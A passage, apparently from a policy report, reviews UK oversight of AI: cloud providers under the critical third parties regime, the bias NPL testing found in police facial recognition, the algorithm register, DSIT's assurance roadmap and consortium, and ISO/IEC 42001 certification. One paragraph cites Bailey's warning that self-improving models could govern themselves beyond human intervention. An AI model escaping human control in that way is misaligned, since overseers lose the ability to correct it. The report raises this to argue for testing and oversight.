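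The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, but the Treasury designated no companies for another twenty months. The Treasury Committee said it could not see why this was taking so long, and asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The regulators can now require these companies to test themselves against severe scenarios, report incidents to them and to affected firms, and submit to reviews by outside experts, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Banks keep all their duties to manage outsourcing risks.

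The designations meet only part of the Committee's request. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the four designated providers, though banks can use many AI models through the designated clouds. Breeden had said that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if its failure would threaten financial stability. But the regime covers failures and disruption, so a provider would probably not breach it if its model ran without outages but recommended the wrong insurance to a million households. The regulators would have to pursue each bank under the Consumer Duty.

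According to Linklaters, from 2027 firms must tell regulators more about the suppliers they depend on. This may give the Treasury better information for choosing which suppliers to designate next. The EU has already designated 19 suppliers under its similar regime, though it also has many more financial firms to protect.

### Bailey's case for testing first

At the end of August, Bailey took the argument beyond finance. He told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI would cross national borders and that many jurisdictions had no protocols for releasing frontier models (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A month later, he set out what governments should do first.

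Ingham (2026) reports in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* that Bailey argued the most advanced models were helping to improve themselves. Without a way for people to intervene, Bailey wrote, this resembled "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". The more capable the model, the more society stands to lose if people can't intervene. Bailey therefore wanted rigorous testing before and after release to make sure people could intervene effectively. Formal regulation might follow, but he did not think it was the right place to start. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, quotes him calling testing "essential" for finding weaknesses and establishing confidence in safeguards.

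Detailed rules written in 2023 would have dealt mostly with chatbots that gave bad answers, and might have barely covered agents that spend money. A regulator that tests models before writing detailed rules has a better chance of requiring the right safeguards. Bailey's own institution, the Bank of England, has worked this way, asking banks to validate their models without telling them which kinds to use.

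The Treasury Committee had made the opposing case in January, arguing that people could come to serious harm while regulators watched and learned. A stronger objection is that the ability to intervene, which Bailey wants, requires legal powers as well as testing. A bank can't refuse to let the PRA examine its models, but a frontier developer can withhold a model from British testers or release it after a poor result. MPs have pointed out that nobody in the UK has the power to stop a dangerous system.

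For driverless cars, Parliament created the legal powers first and left the detailed safety principles for later. Financial regulators already have comparable powers over banks. If tests showed that the model behind the household agent was unsafe, regulators could make the bank switch it off, but they would have no general power to make the model's developer repair it.

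## Police facial recognition: independent tests of systems already in use

Police forces can start using facial recognition without anyone's approval, and five bodies share oversight of it, whereas banks answer to supervisors who can make them switch off a faulty AI system. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has tested several of the systems police use. In December 2025 the Home Office published NPL's findings on the software that searches the Police National Database. By then, police had been searching the database by face for about twelve years.

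### Live and retrospective searches

In live facial recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If it finds a close resemblance, it alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. A retrospective search compares an image the police already have, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with stored photographs. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone and check their identity on the spot. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, and police made 252,798 retrospective searches.

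The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a possible match when the score is above the match threshold. Reporting the wrong person is a false positive, and missing the right one is a false negative. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more false negatives.

Suppose police make 1,000 searches for people whose photographs are in the database and 1,000 for people whose photographs are not. At the error rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the study of the national database software, the results would be:

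| Threshold | People missed, out of 1,000 in the database | Searches with a false match, out of 1,000 for people not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would prevent 27 false matches but lose 71 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the crimes are and how carefully officers check a match before acting on it.

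Live recognition has a further problem, because nearly everyone who passes the camera is innocent. Suppose cameras at a festival scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Officers get 18 correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{18}{18+100} \approx 15\%.$$

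The Metropolitan Police does much better than this. POST reports that with a threshold of 0.6, only 10 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, and the false-positive rate was 0.0003%. At that rate the festival would probably produce no false alerts. These figures don't include wanted people who walked past unrecognised, because a missed face triggers no alert.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

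South Wales Police was already using live facial recognition when the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that its use had been unlawful. As Computer Weekly explains, the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data or considered whether the technology might discriminate.

In August 2021, the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for a test, according to the National Physical Laboratory (2023), which then examined NEC's NeoFace software for both forces. The results came out in April 2023, about twenty months later. Computer Weekly reports that false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56 and affected more Black people than Asian or White people. Police could reduce the problem by keeping the threshold higher.

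The Metropolitan Police had paused its live deployments. It said the study gave it the confidence to resume them, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, although the campaign group Big Brother Watch thought the software was still not accurate enough. The test came years after police first used the technology, but it informed a decision about whether and how to keep using it.

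### The test of the national database

For the national database, NPL tested an algorithm made by Cognitec. It reused photographs of 401 volunteers it had recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets for the earlier study. Of these, 168 were White, 111 Black, 98 Asian and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. NPL searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

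With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Large differences between groups appeared once NPL applied a threshold:

| Group | Correct match found, threshold 0.9 | False match, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
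| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

The sample included only 60 Black women, so their true false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% would be far above the rate for White women. The ratio between the two groups is less informative because it changes so much with the threshold. It is almost 100 to one at 0.8 but about five to one at 0.7, where false matches are much more common for both groups (72% for Black women and 15% for White women). At 0.9 there were no false matches.

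A false match affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search image. NPL estimated who would be falsely matched if the search images reflected the mix of people police arrest. Black women would appear in about 1% of the images but make up 9% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.7. White men would appear in 69% of the images and make up 29% of the false top matches.

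NPL's conditions were easier than real police work. Its photographs were sharp, whereas police often search with poor stills from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, at roughly 19 million photographs, and so contains many more lookalikes. If every photograph were as likely to cause a false match as those in the test, the false-positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to

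$$1-(1-0.002)^{106} \approx 19\%.$$

This estimate is rough, because the real database has a different mix of people and blurred images change the scores. But the 0.2% figure is clearly a poor guide to how often police get a false match.

### Who knew about the bias

Police gained the ability to search the national database by face in 2013, and the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the NPL study. The Home Office commissioned the study in winter 2023. Its own tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and uneven performance across racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

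Wilding and Boffey reported that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That fall doesn't show how much useful information the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been correct and others would have been lookalikes that officers had to spend time ruling out. The reported documents don't include the crucial figure, which is how many were correct. In NPL's test, the stricter setting lost few correct matches, but it might lose many more with blurred images.

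Police chiefs also relied on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to review every match and look for other evidence. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

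The bodies meant to oversee the police could not challenge the reversal at the time. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the post of biometrics commissioner had been vacant for just under a year until November 2025. Police made roughly 350,000 searches between the reversal and the publication of the study, at about 25,000 a month.

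The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the Home Office's summary says that the police setting finds the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

### What changed after publication

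The ICO first asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" rather than using its power to halt data processing. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, said police had begun using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Police chiefs reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

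The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, weaken the case for relying on human checks. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), inspectors found that some officers had relied on possible matches without checking them enough, and that forces did not always record their searches. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Forces therefore seem unlikely to have gone back to the stricter threshold, under which only 14% of searches had returned possible matches.

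The ICO has audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO (2025) said its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information rather than on a detailed assessment of the technology. A force could therefore do well in an audit while using a biased algorithm. Essex Police was more cautious than the national police chiefs. It paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

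The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. It says that this time it compared bidders' software in its own test environment before choosing, and then had NPL test the winner. It planned an operational trial for early 2026. In November it said that forces could start using the new algorithm "from next year", more than two years after police chiefs learned that the old one was biased.

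The Home Office now describes the replacement as proven to be "without bias". A test of this kind cannot establish that, because a few hundred volunteers are enough to reveal a large bias but the test may miss a small one. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm falsely matched 1.2% of Black women and no White women, and NPL did not count that difference as statistically significant either.

Testing could easily have kept up with this technology. The old algorithm will have been in use for at least five years, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) can test new software on the photographs it already has, as it did for a newer live system (NPL, 2026). Most of the delay came from commissioning the test late and then acting slowly on its results.

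### The public register of algorithms

The government also has a public register that could have made the system easier to scrutinise. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, public bodies publish a record of what an algorithm does, what data it uses, what risks it poses and how staff check its results. In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments by policy, not law. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them.

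Departments were slow to comply. In January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that about 32 were already using AI. The register has since grown, but no one can say what share of government algorithms it covers because there is no full inventory of them. Police forces don't have to publish records, though a few have, and departments can withhold details that might harm law enforcement.

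Even a complete register would not provide third-party assurance, because each body describes its own system. The register would be more useful if every record included the latest independent test results and the settings in use. With that information, the public could have seen both the bias and the decision to lower the threshold again.

### The proposed law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Police rely on their general common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. The equality duty requires forces to consider whether their technology discriminates, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or a threshold to use. The ICO, the EHRC, the police inspectorate, the police complaints body and the biometrics commissioner all have a role in oversight, an arrangement the government considers inefficient.

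The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework on 4 December 2025, the same day it published the NPL study. It responded eleven months later in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promising legislation and a single oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that police technologies will need rigorous independent testing for bias and that forces will have to follow a statutory code. In extreme cases, the new oversight body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a system.

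The government doesn't want to lose the benefits of the technology. It says fixed live cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year, though this is weaker evidence because crime might have fallen without the cameras.

Compulsory testing would be an improvement, but police chiefs already had a competent test in September 2024 and chose to keep using the setting that produced more bias. The law would also need to require prompt disclosure of results to the watchdog and specify who decides whether a system can stay in use after a bad result. A sensible default would be to use the stricter threshold until the police could show it was losing too many correct matches.

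The government has not settled these points. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is expected to contain the new rules. Meanwhile, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

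## The government's plan for a third-party assurance market

The police had a national laboratory to test their facial recognition software, but a company that wants an outside check of its recruitment tool usually has to hire a private firm, and it may struggle to tell a good firm from a bad one. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 aimed to improve this market by offering assurance firms help with professional standards, training, access to information, and research. It did not require anyone to buy their services.

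### How big is the market?

The government estimated that the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 had 524 companies, employed about 12,500 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). It said the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell.

Most of these figures come from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which studied the market for DSIT's 2024 report. The contract for what appears to be this study ended in March 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2023), so the figures probably describe the market as it was in early 2024 at the latest.

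The count of 524 covers DSIT's four groups (specialists, AI developers, diversified firms and companies that do the work in-house) and excludes charities and universities. According to DSIT, the specialists and developers employ 96% of the workers. That leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, an average of fewer than three each. Each firm counts once, however many of its staff work on AI assurance.

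The roadmap also mentions 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and attributes that number to the 2024 report. But the number isn't in the report's main text, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it. The likeliest explanation is that 524 includes foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain and 161 excludes them, but this is a guess. The 524 figure is better documented. For a buyer who wants an independent specialist, the most useful figure is 84, the number of specialists.

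The projection is shakier than the counts. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* gives a figure of £6.53 billion for 2035, on the assumption that the market keeps growing about as fast as it did in the previous five years, even if many barriers remain. If $V$ is the value in 2035 in billions of pounds, the annual growth rate over the eleven years is

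$$\left(\frac{V}{1.01}\right)^{1/11} - 1,$$

or about 18% for Frontier's figure and 30% for the government's. The roadmap contains no calculation to justify the difference.

Some publications have also misreported the higher figure. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* applied it to the whole AI market. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gave it an earlier date, 2030, perhaps because the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, had published a separate estimate of over £18 billion a year by then. Frontier's £6.53 billion is the safer figure for planning, though five years is a short record for such a young market.

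### What holds the market back

One of the four barriers the roadmap identifies is that buyers can't easily judge quality. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed in 2025, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. Some of the tools on sale may also be poor. DSIT cited a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, in which 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or used measures that could lead to harm. The roadmap reports this as 38% of tools that "may utilise" such measures, which is a stronger claim because a guide can mention a measure without using it.

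Skilled people are also scarce. The Alan Turing Institute studied AI auditors for DSIT and found that they need to understand the technology, the law, the sector they work in and a system's effects on society. Few courses teach this combination, so assurance firms mostly train people themselves. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* said there was "no university course for this" and described learning by following software suppliers on LinkedIn and attending their product demonstrations. This is a worrying way to learn how to judge products, because the suppliers are trying to sell them.

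The third barrier is access to information. To check the triage tool thoroughly, an assessor might need its training data, its algorithm, the limits of its intended use and the supplier's procedure for approving updates. A review of the supplier's governance might need only documents. Because nobody has agreed what each kind of check requires, the assessor and the supplier have to negotiate access every time. Secure enclaves can solve part of this problem by letting an assessor test a model in a sealed computing environment without taking a copy of it. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have piloted such enclaves.

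Finally, there is little research on new methods of assurance. Assurance firms rarely see how developers build their systems, and investors have little incentive to pay for the research. DSIT's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on ways to audit AI systems for bias.

### People, processes or firms

DSIT considered three ways to help buyers recognise good assurance:

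| Remedy | What an outside body would assess | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profession | The skills and conduct of individual assessors | People can learn new methods as AI changes | Few courses exist, and the scope of the profession is unclear |
| Certified processes | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get the same check from different firms | Certification is slow and costly, and discourages firms from updating the method |
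| Accredited firms | The competence and impartiality of an organisation | Foreign customers may recognise the accreditation | Few suitable standards exist |

The government chose to start with the assurance profession, and its roadmap did not cover certification of AI products. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Quality assurance* explains that creating a profession usually involves training or certificates, and can include a code of conduct, a membership body and regular checks on competence. Some professions also have titles protected by law. DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard for judging people who work in computer security.

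DSIT's main reason was that the market was too immature for the other two remedies. Methods were still changing, and certifying one could imply a consensus that did not exist. But the same problem affects a profession, because an examiner can't mark a candidate's bias audit without some agreement on what a good one looks like. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reports the institute's view that if the government relies on market incentives instead of regulation, organisations will first have to create shared definitions and practices. The institute also wanted general and sector-specific standards, according to MLex's *Regulation, standards to drive professionalization in AI assurance, institute says* (2025).

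The pace of AI development is a better reason. Most of what an assessor knows about statistics, law and hospitals will still be useful when the next model arrives, but a certified test may no longer be. If certification took as long as it does under the Common Criteria, the test could be out of date before the certifier had finished.

However, a qualified assessor can still do a poor job if the employer allows only two days or the developer withholds the data. Only the third remedy, accreditation, examines the firm. DSIT also had less reason to delay certifying narrow technical checks. International standards for measuring bias, for example, already existed, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) was using one in a commercial service that tests algorithms and datasets. Starting with the profession was sensible, but DSIT could have begun certifying one or two of these checks at the same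 time.

### The consortium

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after it published the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, leads the consortium. The other members of the core group are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall. No AI developer belongs to the core group, but techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs an advisory group for companies.

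BCS says the consortium will run for an initial year. In that time it has to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a list of the information required for different kinds of check. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds recommendations on data standards and the growth of the profession, and suggests that a register of practitioners is likely. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), auditors would probably be the first to get a professional certificate, because auditing is the most mature part of the market.

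By late September, work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was under way, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). All three are due by about June 2027, some 21 months after the roadmap. At the pace METR measured in November, the time horizon of the best AI models would grow more than fiftyfold over those 21 months. The delay matters more for the list of information that assessors need than for the code of ethics, which should go out of date slowly. An assessor of an AI agent may want records of every action it took, which nobody would have asked for when assessing a credit-scoring formula.

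Several consortium members also stand to gain from their own recommendations. BCS offers professional registration, and it called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the consortium. It now wants the whole AI industry to professionalise (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). BSI sells audits, and UKAS charges for accreditation. These organisations know more than anyone else in Britain about running such schemes, so it would be hard to leave them out. But the government should ask someone who doesn't sell such schemes whether the qualifications they propose improve assessments.

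### The Centre for AI Measurement and the £11 million fund

The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to encourage research into new ways of assuring highly capable AI. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) said the Fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. Its first round was supposed to open for applications in spring 2026.

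In January 2026 the government announced a £10.5 million Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes it as a central pillar of the Fund. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030 (DSIT, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026), so it is worth about £2.6 million a year. DSIT awarded it without competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. That is plausible, since NPL is the national measurement institute.

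Measurement science could help assurance firms. Suppose two firms test the same chatbot, and one reports that it makes up facts in 2% of its answers while the other reports 6%. The firms may have asked different questions, counted partly true answers differently or tested too few answers to get a precise result. A customer can't tell which explanation is right. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the Centre will work on defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty and producing results that others can repeat.

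In September the Centre asked assurance firms, developers, buyers and regulators what they could not currently test and where public money would help. The answers would help it decide which problems to address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The call closed on 9 October, and NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November, so the Centre was still choosing its first problems a year after the roadmap. Its contract requires at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint projects or industry events in total. An organisation with £10.5 million should meet these targets easily, but they don't measure whether any assurance firm uses the results.

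Most of the Innovation Fund seems to have gone to the Centre. NPL calls the Centre a "cornerstone" of the Fund, and Crick describes it as part of the Fund. If the Centre's £10.5 million contract came out of the £11 million Fund, £500,000 is left for other projects, about as much as the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave to four teams. The accounting isn't entirely clear, because the contract is worth £12.6 million with VAT, which is more than the whole Fund. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also listed the Fund and the Centre as separate measures in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

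The funding round promised for spring 2026 appears not to have taken place. In July the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the £11 million as money that the Fund "will issue". In September techUK was planning to discuss what the Fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". NPL's programme for the November launch mentioned "future funding and support opportunities", so some grants may follow. Computer Weekly reported that, at the time of the consortium's launch, the government also announced £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, about eighteen times the size of the Innovation Fund.

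Some of this work continued after DSIT was abolished, a month after the consortium's launch, and BIST seems to have taken over at least part of it. The government speaker in NPL's programme was Catherine Page, a deputy director at BIST whose job covers AI adoption and AI sector growth.

### When the client pays

In most private assurance, the developer chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Many firms also sell advice, so they may assess a system they helped design.

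The arrangement can mislead buyers even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a recruitment tool deserves to fail, but tests are imprecise and each assessor has a 20% chance of passing it. The developer hires five assessors, who work independently, and publishes only the best result. Its chance of having at least one pass to show customers is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and makers of medical devices pay the approved bodies that assess them. Both systems work tolerably well, and assessors have a reason to be strict, because approval from one known for passing everything is worth little. But both systems also have an authority that can punish bad work, and AI assurance has no equivalent regulator. The MHRA can withdraw an approved body's designation, and in 2023 the accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion,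 a construction company that had collapsed in 2018. Auditors sometimes fail badly even though their profession is long established and has codes, exams and fines.

The buyer could pay for the assessment instead, but a hundred hospitals would waste money if each paid for the same test of the triage tool. The supplier might also tell the hospitals' assessors less than it would tell its own. Hospitals could reduce both problems by sharing the cost of one assessment and making the assessor's access to information a condition of the sale.

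The consortium's code of ethics could also address some of these conflicts by barring assessors from checking systems they had advised on and requiring them to publish a list of all their assessments, including those with bad results. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, welcomed the government's attention to the independence and ethics of assurance providers. BCS says the code will cover independence, but it will be voluntary. An assessor who broke it might lose their place on the register but could keep working, because no law reserves the job or the title for registered people.

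DSIT reasonably thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body for such a young industry. Giving registered assessors a legal monopoly would be dangerous while nobody can say what assessors need to know. A voluntary code can also become almost compulsory if large customers write it into their contracts, and the government could start by writing it into its own.

### Demand without a legal duty

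All four barriers in the roadmap make it harder to supply good assurance. But techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) reports that weak demand is also a problem in that sector, and Frontier Economics found the same across the economy. DSIT's 2024 report estimated that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they do. Most existing customers wanted to protect their reputations and may not have appreciated what else assurance could do.

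Part of the reason is that the company paying for assurance does not get all the benefit. Suppose a thorough audit of the triage tool costs £60,000. By finding faults early, it saves the supplier £40,000 in repairs and complaints, and saves hospitals and patients £50,000. The audit is worth £90,000, but the supplier would lose £20,000 by paying for it. Economists call this problem a positive externality. Frontier listed it as a market barrier and listed incentives to use assurance as a possible remedy. The roadmap included no such incentives.

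techUK is more optimistic. It says investors are asking for evidence of assurance before they put money into a company, insurers are considering it when they decide what to cover, and buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. These are good reasons to expect demand to grow without a new law, but techUK gives no figures for how common they are, and some of its members sell assurance. Existing regulation may help too. DRCF's *AI Assurance*, published by a forum of UK digital regulators, notes that Ofcom's guidance on risk assessments recommends that online services consider the results of outside assessments. That is advice, however, and a service can follow the guidance without hiring anyone.

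A general legal duty to buy assurance would increase demand, but not necessarily for good assurance. Companies that only want to satisfy the law will look for the cheapest assessment that satisfies it, and there are too few skilled assessors to check every AI system. It would be better to start by requiring assurance in contracts for high-risk uses in public services, where the government is the customer and can refuse a weak assessment. In 2024 DSIT planned to make AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool for companies, part of government purchasing. The tool might improve companies' habits, but it wouldn't provide third-party assurance.

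### An anchor role for AISI

Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri proposed in November 2026 that AISI should anchor the domestic assurance market. They argue that AISI can no longer rely on early access to American models, and that it can offer more than pre-release testing. Its free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new assurance firms and give them people to hire who already know how to use it.

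Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also use government purchasing to create demand. They think some uses of AI, especially in critical national infrastructure such as power and water, will need "sovereign assurance" from British firms. AISI would help set the requirements, UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and public bodies would have a list of approved suppliers. Being on the list could also help those firms win private contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its current role as a security research body, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

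The proposal addresses the weak demand that the roadmap mostly ignores. It would also give buyers a reason to trust the firms on the list, since AISI knows how to test advanced models and doesn't depend on developers' fees. But it is doubtful that, as claimed, no other public body is better placed. DSIT has already contracted NPL to help industry develop and validate assurance tools, and UKAS knows how to assess firms. AISI's expertise is in frontier models and security, which would be valuable for checking an AI agent that controls part of the power grid but much less useful for checking a recruitment tool. A preference for British firms could also exclude better foreign ones and raise prices while the domestic market is small.

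A narrower role for AISI would keep most of the benefits. It could write the technical requirements for a few critical uses of frontier models, while NPL improves the measurements and UKAS judges the firms. The industry is already interested in this part of the market. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), published by techUK on 30 November, sets out how to build trust, accountability and skills for AI in essential services. Operators of power stations and water networks are used to strict safety checks, so they may need less persuading than most customers to pay for independent checks.

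## Management-system certificates and accreditation

The assurance consortium is still writing its code of ethics, but a company can already buy an accredited certificate for the way it manages AI. The certificate shows that the company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires an AI management system, which is a set of policies, duties and records that determine, for example, who assesses the risks of each AI product, who approves changes to it and how senior managers check that staff follow the rules.

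A certification body audits the company, and UKAS assesses the certification body. UKAS uses two further standards, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of any kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for audits of AI management. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, so few hospitals will have read it. However, India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many clauses of both standards in a free checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

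### Auditing the triage tool's supplier

If the supplier of the triage tool wants a certificate, it first decides whether to certify the whole company or only one department. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen from the standard.

In the first stage of the audit, the auditor mostly reads documents to check whether the management system makes sense on paper and whether the supplier is ready for the second stage. According to ISMS.online's *How long does ISO 42001 take*, the auditor goes through the supplier's AI policy, its risk and impact assessments, and the results of its internal audit and management review.

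In the second stage, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents require by interviewing them, watching them work and sampling records. The standards don't list whom to interview, but at this supplier the auditor would probably interview the manager responsible for AI, the engineer who approves updates and whoever answers complaints from hospitals. The auditor might pick three recent updates and ask who approved each and what test results they had seen. But the clauses that NABCB reproduces do not require the auditor to run the tool on any patients' records.

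ISO/IEC 42006 also gives auditors some help with developers who withhold information. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the developer intends to keep anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the developer grants access.

Elevate Consult, a consultancy, puts the first stage of the audit at one or two days for most organisations and the second at three to nine or more, with up to 30 for large ones. The two stages are usually four to twelve weeks apart. A compulsory annex to ISO/IEC 42006 governs how much time auditors must spend, so a certification body can't win customers by offering a one-day audit.

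Auditors need more experience in computing than in AI. Each must have an education equivalent to a degree, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training, and recent auditing experience. For a transitional period of up to two years, a lead auditor can count three information security audits in place of three AI audits, which was probably unavoidable in a new market. One year of AI-related work is not long for someone who has to judge whether a supplier tested a language model properly, but the audit team can bring in a technical expert to advise it.

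The rules on independence are stricter than in most private assurance. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and the people who carry out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. The supplier still chooses and pays the certification body. UKAS can withdraw accreditation from a body that does poor work, but accreditation is voluntary, so the body could keep selling unaccredited certificates.

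### Renewal, suspension and withdrawal

Auditors class each failure to meet the standard as major or minor. If the supplier had never assessed the risks of its tool, that would probably be major, while a few missing training records might be minor. The certification body can't grant the certificate until it verifies that the supplier has fixed every major failure, but it can accept a plan for fixing minor ones.

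The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year, with the first visit due within 12 months, and carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires. Between visits, the supplier must promptly report anything that could affect its ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner, the loss of key technical staff or a major change to its processes. The certification body can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

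The certification body must suspend the certificate if the supplier seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses to allow the regular audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the supplier still hasn't solved the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows it to exclude the part of the business that doesn't meet the requirements. The supplier must then stop advertising the certification it has lost, but it can keep selling the triage tool, since no law requires it to hold a certificate.

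### A new model under an old certificate

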